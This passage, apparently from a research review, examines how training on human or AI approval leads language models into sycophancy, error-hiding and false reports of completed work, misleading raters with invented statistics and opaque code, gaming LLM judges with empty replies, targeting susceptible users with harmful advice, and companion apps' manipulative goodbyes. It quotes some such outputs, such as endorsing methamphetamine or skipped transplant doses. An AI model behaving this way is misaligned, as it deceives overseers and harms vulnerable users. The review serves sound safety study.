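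Approval may still have had more influence than the table suggests. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so the smaller models may have learned sycophancy from them. In all three model families, the preferred replies also showed more of an internal pattern associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favor sycophancy. The results may not carry over to RLHF with a separate reward model, because in the preference stage these models learned from stored pairs of replies rather than from a reward model's scores for replies they had just written. Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with a reward model was more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement learning.

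In 2023, Sharma and colleagues observed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. They pointed out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but it didn't. The evidence fits the view that models pick up much of their sycophancy from text and example replies, and that approval training often fails to remove it and sometimes makes it worse. How much worse probably depends on who gives the ratings and how hard developers optimize for them.

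Sycophancy remains common in 2026. The final versions in the table still abandoned correct answers about half the time under pressure and sided with users' opinions more than 90% of the time. They have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to the much larger commercial assistants. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after the GPT-4o rollback, remained substantially sycophantic when people asked it for open-ended advice. Factual tests can miss this, because an assistant that reliably corrects a wrong date may still tell people they were right to quarrel with a friend.

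## Work that looks better than it is

A rater who doesn't care whether an agent agrees with her can still overrate its work, because she often sees only part of it. In a 2017 experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging it from a single camera angle. The hand could win their approval by moving between the ball and the camera, which looked the same as holding the ball. Language models also do much of their work out of sight. When ChatGPT searches the web, the user who rates the answer doesn't see the pages it used.

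### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches an agent when its evaluator sees only some of the evidence. In the paper's model, a careful evaluator considers every course of events that could have produced what she sees, estimates how likely each one is, and rates the work at its average value across them, weighted by likelihood. Standard RLHF treats this average, the work's apparent value, as its true value, so with enough data it trains the agent to maximize how good its work looks to her.

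When the apparent value is higher than the true value, the difference is an overestimation error. When it is lower, the difference is an underestimation error. Averaged over everything an agent does, these quantities satisfy

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing an agent with a reference agent:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's overestimation error is higher, and so is its apparent value.
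- **Overjustification:** the agent's underestimation error is lower, but so is its true value.

An overjustifying agent gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but gives up too much performance on the task to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

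Their main theorem compares the agent whose work is truly best with the agent whose work looks best. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that neither agent is also the best by the other's standard. Under these assumptions, the agent whose work looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation. That agent has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so the left side is larger. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation is deceptive inflation here because apparent value has also risen, and less underestimation is overjustification because true value has also fallen.

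### The hidden error message

In the simplest example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The user rates the agent after reading a log. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10, while a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can add a short command that keeps any error message out of the log. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further point.

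Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5). She therefore rates such a log at −2, higher than the −4 she gives a failure she can see.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
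| Tries CUDA and lets errors show | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors over the honest agent. Both agents' successes look the same to evaluators, who score each hidden failure 2 points higher than they would if they could see the error.

An agent that hides its errors gains 5 points over showing them if the user takes a silent log as innocent, and loses r points, the extra penalty for hiding, if she doesn't. Hiding therefore looks better than showing when her suspicion of a silent log is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, she must be more than 83% sure that the silence means a hidden failure before the agent has reason to be open. If r is 20, 20% is enough. This is the detection threshold g/(g + c) from the loan example, with g = 5 and c = r.

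Suspicion can also make the agent behave worse, because the user distrusts every silent log, including those of an agent that sensibly stopped. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of working. Stopping is now the best choice, worth 1, while trying in the open is worth −2.5 on average. But if the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4. RLHF then selects the agent that makes a nearly hopeless attempt in full view to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification. Less suspicion wouldn't lead RLHF to select the agent that stops, because the agent that hides errors looks better on average, however suspicious the user is. It leaves the same silent log as stopping when its attempt fails, and a log that shows a success when the attempt works.

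Lang and colleagues trained agents on feedback from a simulated user. In this example, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at the predicted level of user suspicion. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real users are fooled. The result also depends on the user being wrong about the agent. If the user knew exactly how often it hid errors and reasoned perfectly about its logs, apparent and true value would be equal on average. Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

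The researchers also tried giving the training algorithm a model of what the user could see and what she would infer from it. In four test cases where standard RLHF led to poor behavior, the corrected version found the best behavior in three, though the researchers say one of those was luck. In the case shown in the table, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her ratings can't be used to work out how she values the two separately. The correction also requires an exact model of her beliefs, which nobody has for a real person.

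### Credit for work that never happened

A second example from Lang and colleagues shows how an agent can gain by skipping the work. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. The normal log records only errors, so a log without errors could mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. A working installation earns 5 points, a visible failure loses 1 point, and the chance of success is again one half.

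Trying to install NumPy is actually worth 2 points on average (2.5 − 0.5), and skipping the installation is worth nothing. But suppose the user is 90% confident that a silent log means NumPy is installed. Skipping then appears to be worth 4.5 points, and trying only 1.75, because half of the attempts end in a visible error. RLHF therefore selects the agent that skips the installation.

Making the user less trusting doesn't help. Skipping leaves exactly the same log as a quiet success and never risks an error message, so it looks better than honest, quiet work at any level of trust, and these ratings never lead the agent to do the work quietly. If her confidence falls below 30%, the agent attempts the installation, but with a long, detailed log that she would rather not read and that lowers her payoff by a point whenever the installation succeeds.

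In these examples, the agent can suppress errors but has no other control over the log. An assistant that reports on its own work can write anything. Lang and colleagues don't model this case mathematically, but they describe an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells her they are growing. An agent that maximizes approval should have more incentive to make a false report than to stay silent, because the report can make the user more confident that the work was done. If the message "NumPy is installed" raised the user's confidence from 50% to 90%, skipping the job would look worth 4.5 points instead of 2.5.

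In documentation cited by Lang and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its 2024 model o1 sometimes knowingly gave users incorrect information or left out something important. This finding alone doesn't show that approval training caused the behavior, and o1 is now an old model.

### A test with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether approval training makes bad work harder for people to recognize. The team compared how well people judged a model's work before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers. Nobody instructed the models to mislead anyone or trained them on examples of deception.

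The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from a dataset called QuALITY. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The raters, 35 people hired through a freelancing site, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

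The second task used programming problems from a collection called APPS. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. In both tasks, the raters judged the two versions of the model on 250 questions without knowing which version they were judging. No rater saw the same question twice.

Training used three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Whether a program passed those two tests predicted the raters' verdicts almost as well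 as one rater's verdict predicted another's.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

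The main results are in the first and last rows, where the rate at which raters approved wrong work rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues measured this rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increases. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved.

In the first setting, raters were less accurate than a coin toss would have been. Their mistakes also rose by much more than their approvals did. If correctness hardly changed, raters must have rejected more right answers as well as approved more wrong ones, so the training seems to have made both the model's right and wrong answers harder to judge.

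The raters put similar effort into both versions. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with each, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible people don't account for the result. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

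### Invented statistics and tangled code

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds toward open-access journals. The original model defended a wrong answer with the general claim that publishers would have more money to invest. The trained model defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, which named a study and gave exact sums for the British and American economies. A rater agreed, saying that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. The false citation in the loan example works the same way.

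The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even raters who checked the passage. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its logical errors were subtler.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, against 58.3% for the original model's program. It was also harder to read, because it was a single block of nested loops and conditions. The original model's program had its mistake in a separate function, where a rater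 could easily find it. Across the wrong programs, training led to fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which were the weaker check.

No person read the programs during training, and the reward depended only on two tests, so confusing readers can't be why the model learned to write tangled code. Training rewarded passing simple tests, which happened to match one of the ways the raters checked the programs. The poor readability was a side effect that made their other method of checking less useful.

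A method that looks for signs of bad behavior in a model's internal activity did no better than chance at spotting the trained model's wrong programs. It had been almost perfect on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. Detectors that work on planted deception may therefore miss misleading work that arises by accident.

### The re-examination

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, having examined the code and repeated part of the work. They found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could not check the argument against the story and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

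The model being trained was given little of the story either, because the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set no longer contained enough to answer the question. These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgment, though it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the whole story. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

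Training gave the model little chance to raise its reward by being right, so it could raise it mainly by exploiting the evaluator's errors. It learned to bluff while knowing less about the story than the human raters later did. The experiment is therefore a poor example of a capable agent outwitting a weaker evaluator.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full story available to both the model and the reward model. Reward and accuracy rose together, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. The researchers give the final accuracy as 70% in one place and 72% in another, and the starting accuracy as 36% or 49%. Guessing on questions with two possible answers would give 50%.

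Besides providing the full story, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the instructions to tell the judge to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story. In a further run, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but cut the stories again. Accuracy fell back to near chance, which suggests that access to the story accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. But by their definition, there was no reward hacking even with the cut stories, so something other than the missing text had contributed to it in the original setup.

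They count a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. This is stricter than the original claim, because Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A run with rising reward and flat accuracy would fit that finding but not count as hacking. The run with cut stories is therefore weaker evidence against the original paper than the run with full stories, where accuracy clearly improved.

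The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about 30% or 35% of the problem descriptions (Chandna and colleagues give both figures) and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest this limit may have encouraged dense, tangled programs. They didn't repeat the experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a real rater, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They also argued that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that companies without the resources of the largest developers may still do so. They said they had built flaws into the reward but had never rewarded deceiving people.

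The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since nobody can read several thousand words closely in three minutes. The human raters could still search the passage for a quotation, though, and the reward model couldn't. The reply is much less convincing for the model being trained, which isn't standing in for a hurried rater. Without the story, that model can't answer both honestly and well, which a developer would normally want it to be able to do.

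The re-examination covers one of the three settings and includes no new study with human raters, so the measurements of people's mistakes still stand. A model trained on flawed rewards misled people more often, although no one had asked it to. The experiment doesn't show that competent RLHF would have the same effect, and its figures for the reading task probably greatly overestimate what would happen in practice. The programming result is more reliable, though it comes from ten raters and a small, now obsolete model. Neither side disputes that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say that it has already happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback.

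### AI judges that reward an empty answer

An AI judge can read the whole passage every time, but it may fail in ways a person wouldn't. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a failure when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a language model to answer questions, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded answers that it judged to match the correct ones. The trained model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as correct.

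The researchers then tested ten empty replies on a range of judges. Some of the replies were openings of this kind, in four languages, and the others were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The table gives the share of questions in a multi-subject test set on which each judge accepted an empty reply as correct.

| Judge | Average over ten empty replies | Most successful empty reply |
|---|---|---|
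| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These judges, unlike those in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the correct answer and only needed to compare replies with it, so giving a judge the correct answer doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. Larger judges weren't necessarily safer, since Qwen2.5 72B accepted empty replies far more often than the version a tenth of its size. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped considerably.

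The two strongest judges in the table were hard to fool, but how low the error rate has to be depends on the task. A model gets more reward from an empty reply whenever the judge accepts it more often than a real attempt. If the judge accepts empty replies 4% of the time, a model that solves half of its problems still gets more reward by trying, but one that solves only 2% gets twice as much from empty replies. Even a good judge can therefore train a model to give up on the hardest problems. The judges' error rates also varied between test sets. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, o1 accepted the reply "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

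Zhao and colleagues used more training to largely fix judge models' tendency to accept empty replies. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A small judge model trained on this mixture accepted almost no empty replies, including ones not seen in training, and its grades on real answers still closely matched those of human graders.

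The repair was fairly easy because the fault was obvious. A developer who sees a single reply that reads "Solution" knows something is wrong, and can label thousands of similar replies without any expertise. Wen and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the misleading output also convinces people. A developer who checks a few of the reading model's answers may find the invented statistics as persuasive as the raters did, and conclude that the model has improved.

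## Learning to single out susceptible users

A model in ordinary RLHF usually has no information about the paid rater, so training can reinforce only tricks that work on raters in general. But an assistant trained on its own users' ratings can read their messages and sometimes a stored profile of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model can learn from this information. The models learned to encourage harmful behavior in the few simulated users who rewarded it, while giving everyone else normal advice.

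### Users as evaluators

A user also has a stake in the conversation that a paid rater lacks. Suppose a bank customer with a gambling problem asks the assistant whether to borrow against her house for one last bet. She wants a yes, so she may rate a yes 9 and a warning 3, while a paid rater who reads the exchange later gains nothing from a yes. The reply can also change what she does next, and how she feels about what she did can change her next rating.

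Companies still have good reasons to train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and come from the people they want to satisfy. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its GPT-4o update, and some companion apps optimize for similar signals.

### Four simulated services

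Williams and colleagues built four kinds of conversation, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a high rating | Rated replies per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | Support for giving in | 1 |
| Booking | Wants a table, ticket, flight or room, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | 2 |
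| Advice | Is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | Taking the step, which puts the user in a good mood | 2 |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an ideology | Agreement | 1 |

A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions described what that user wanted, such as approval for overspending. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. A reply with a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 6 scored 7.4.

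Training then repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to a new batch of simulated users.
2. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down". From 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.
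4. The updated model starts the next round.

KTO suits thumbs data because it needs only good and bad examples, not two replies to the same message.

The agent is myopic in all four settings. Its objective covers a single reply in therapy and politics, and both rated replies of a short conversation in booking and advice. Nothing that happens to the user afterwards affects the agent's score. The researchers also tried episodes of up to ten replies, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm.

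### What the models learned

The main experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. In these first runs, every user rewarded harmful behavior, which appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

| Setting | Average rating before | Average rating after | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
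| Therapy | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encourage the harmful habit |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 | Hide the failed booking |
| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 | Nudge the user toward the risky step |
| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agree with even extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

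The user making a booking can't see the tool's error message, much like the user in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error. The model often claimed the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had failed.

The advice setting rewards a two-step strategy. A transplant patient asked whether he could skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the model told him that one dose wouldn't make much difference. He skipped it and reported feeling free, and the model congratulated him. The first reply made the happy second exchange possible, so it could raise the total score even if it was rated no higher than a warning would have been. Scoring each reply separately would remove this incentive, but not the incentive to support a harmful habit in therapy, where a single reply determines the whole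 reward.

Some habits carried over to settings where the model had not been trained. The model trained only on advice also lied about bookings, and its average booking rating rose from 2.91 to 7.68. The researchers found the same rise in harmful behavior in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### When 2% of users are susceptible

Many people who ask for help with an addiction would rate honest advice above encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, whom they call "gameable", rewarded support for the harmful habit, while the others rewarded advice against it. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

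Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and behave well with the rest. The researchers illustrated this with two almost identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. When Mateo was open to feedback, the model praised his courage and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When he believed the chatbot was infallible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to yell more often.

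The average ratings show the same split:

| Therapy model | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only susceptible users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

In further tests, half the users were susceptible, and the revealing profiles were replaced with other clues. In one test, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than it had with the "gullible" profiles, perhaps because that description had made it more careful. In other tests, it had no profile. When the opening messages differed only subtly or were identical, it could use the user's next message to tell the groups apart. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users, but also in 20% of conversations with the others.

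### Why the majority's ratings don't protect the minority

If a model had to treat everyone alike, the majority would protect the susceptible users. The first two rows of the ratings table allow a rough estimate. With 2% of users susceptible, giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 6.74 (0.02 × 4.30 + 0.98 × 6.79), while giving everyone encouragement earns only 1.56.

A model that can tell the groups apart can combine these policies, encouraging the susceptible users and advising the others, for an average of 6.83. That is barely higher than 6.74, but the model's reply to a susceptible user affects only that user's rating. In those conversations, encouragement scores 8.61 and good advice 4.30, however many other users there are. A smaller minority gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but doesn't change which reply scores higher.

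Averaging still helps when the model is unsure which users are susceptible. On these figures, encouragement has the higher expected rating only if the model is at least 55% confident that the user is susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, reaching that confidence takes a clue about 61 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A clue 1.25 times as common would be enough if half of users were susceptible. The tests with subtle clues all used an even split, so they don't show that a model could find a 2% minority without an obvious marker.

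The main advantage of anonymous paid raters is that the model can't tell which of them are susceptible. If 2% of them prefer encouragement to good advice, the model still gets the most approval by giving good advice to everyone. This advantage shrinks if the raters hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

### Defenses that shifted the problem

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples from two standard safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

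The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. In one version, they asked it whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, and in another they gave it a long list of principles. In a third, it rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In a fourth, the researchers kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best across the settings.

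In therapy and politics, the veto removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. It seems to have learned from the borderline cases that remained. Suppose the veto accepts harm scores of 1 and 2, and users prefer the replies that score 2. Training then makes the model more permissive, and it may start to write replies that would score 4.

In booking and advice, the veto model missed much of the harm. In booking, it could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding errors from the user was deception. The vetoes could stop the model from claiming false bookings, but the model then discouraged people from booking at all. One user wanted a pass to a film festival and worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. Users discover a false booking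 when they arrive without a ticket, but someone who decides not to go may never learn that the tool failed.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, since the incentive remains after each fix. He also warned that any memory of individual users lets a model exploit their weaknesses. Removing stored profiles would therefore make targeting harder, though users' messages could still reveal who is susceptible. Removing the profiles wouldn't prevent the false bookings, because no user can see the tool's errors. An audience member asked whether developers could train a model to find susceptible users and exclude their ratings. Carroll thought the idea had some promise but hadn't worked it out.

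### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers ran the trained models on two of the sycophancy tests from the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, one on quiz answers and one on feedback. A third test measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

| Therapy model | Quiz answers | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
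| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on the tests as the original. The model with safety data scored best, but it still encouraged harmful habits.

The tests missed the behavior because their prompts cover trivia, poems and arguments, and include no susceptible users, such as someone deciding whether to start gambling again. A model from a related run in which 10% of users were susceptible advised against methamphetamine when someone asked about trying it. When the researchers added two lines describing the person as dependent on the chatbot, it recommended the drug. A useful test therefore has to include the kinds of users and situations that appeared in the model's training, which outside testers may not know. An AI judge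 reading such conversations could catch open encouragement but often missed subtler nudging.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments closer to the problem. People in the US, the UK and India talked to an AI about public policy, finance or health, and the researchers measured both its manipulative behavior and its effect on participants' beliefs and decisions. Even these tests could miss a model that manipulates only a few people if the results are averaged over all participants.

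### How the model justified itself

Williams and colleagues also asked the model trained with 10% susceptible users to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In replying to a man with a methamphetamine addiction, it wrote that a therapist's duty was to help him feel worthy and hopeful, and that the drug was the key to this.

To rule out that excuse, the researchers then described a man who had never used the drug and didn't want to, and added that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. In one it wrote that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the notes as saying that he would die without the drug. It rarely wrote openly about exploiting someone's weaknesses.

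The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding reasons for a conclusion they already favor. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found similar reasoning in all five settings where they gave a model instructions that conflicted with its training. Like other written reasoning, the scratchpad is poor evidence of what the model intended. The instructions also told the model to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal, which may have led to stranger explanations than it would otherwise have given.

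### From simulated users to real ones

The researchers designed these settings to be exploitable. The booking tool always failed, the risky step always felt good afterwards, and the susceptible users were instructed to reward encouragement. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how many real people rate this way. The researchers didn't run the experiment on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The models were also small and are now old. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users resemble the simulated ones. This argument is reasonable if a model can also recognize that minority reliably.

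*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, provides some evidence about real ratings. An AI system classified over 500,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. It assessed each conversation's risk of distorting the user's beliefs, replacing the user's own moral judgment, or leading the user to act against their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

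Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. Users who still believe a falsehood have no reason to mark the conversation down. Ratings were well below average when users had accepted a judgment or taken an action that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message the AI wrote, often because they already regretted it.

The study didn't test whether Claude singled out susceptible people. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, even the most common kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

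Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose among them. The share of risky replies it chose barely changed as it was given more to choose from. The reward model therefore didn't favor risky replies as users' raw ratings had, but it didn't select against them either.

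## Emotional pressure that raises ratings and session length

An agent can also raise its score by making a person feel bad about leaving or giving a low mark. Suppose an AI companion (a chatbot that plays a friend or partner) is scored once per session, and a user tells it she is going to bed. If the score is her rating, the companion could say that anything below five stars would hurt it, and she may give five to avoid being unkind. If the score is the number of messages or minutes, the companion could say it has one more thing to tell her. If she stays to hear it, the score rises even if it wasn't worth hearing.

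The episode here is a whole session, and the agent is myopic because nothing after the session counts toward its score. If the score is the number of messages, the agent has the least to lose when the user says goodbye. Its score stops rising if she leaves, and a reply that annoys her can't lower it. If the score is a rating, one annoying reply at the end can lower the mark for the whole session, so the two kinds of score don't always reward the same behavior.

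### Goodbyes on six companion apps

Most of the evidence comes from studies by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarizes their findings on what happens when users try to leave. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and they did so more often after longer conversations.

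The researchers then audited six apps. They opened a new account or a fresh conversation, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people independently judged whether each was manipulative. The table gives the six tactics they found and each one's share of the manipulative replies. The shares add to 107%, so some replies must have counted under more than one tactic.

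| Tactic | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
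| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, never did.

An early draft of the research put the overall share at 43%, which was later revised to 37.4%. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) also reported 37.4%, and the 2026 summary gives "over one-third". The drop appears to reflect a revised count rather than a change in the apps. The 37.4% is an average over the five apps that used the tactics, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

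### How long people stayed

The researchers followed the audit with three preregistered experiments in which they assigned people to conditions at random. (They also count the audit itself as a study, which is why some summaries mention four experiments.)

In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent one of three prepared goodbyes and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. The researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could end the conversation with a button or continue for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but didn't mention this beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

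| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Words written | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five tactics increased all three measures. The best-known figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to messages sent after the promise of one more thing. That tactic added 3.37 messages, a little over 14 times the neutral average of 0.23. The multiple is so large mainly because people who received a neutral farewell rarely wrote anything more. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added three to four messages of about five words each, and a little over 80 seconds.

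An agent scored on the number of messages or minutes in a conversation would still use emotional pressure, because a small gain is enough to make a reply rank first. The gain could also add up for a company with millions of users, if they respond as the participants did.

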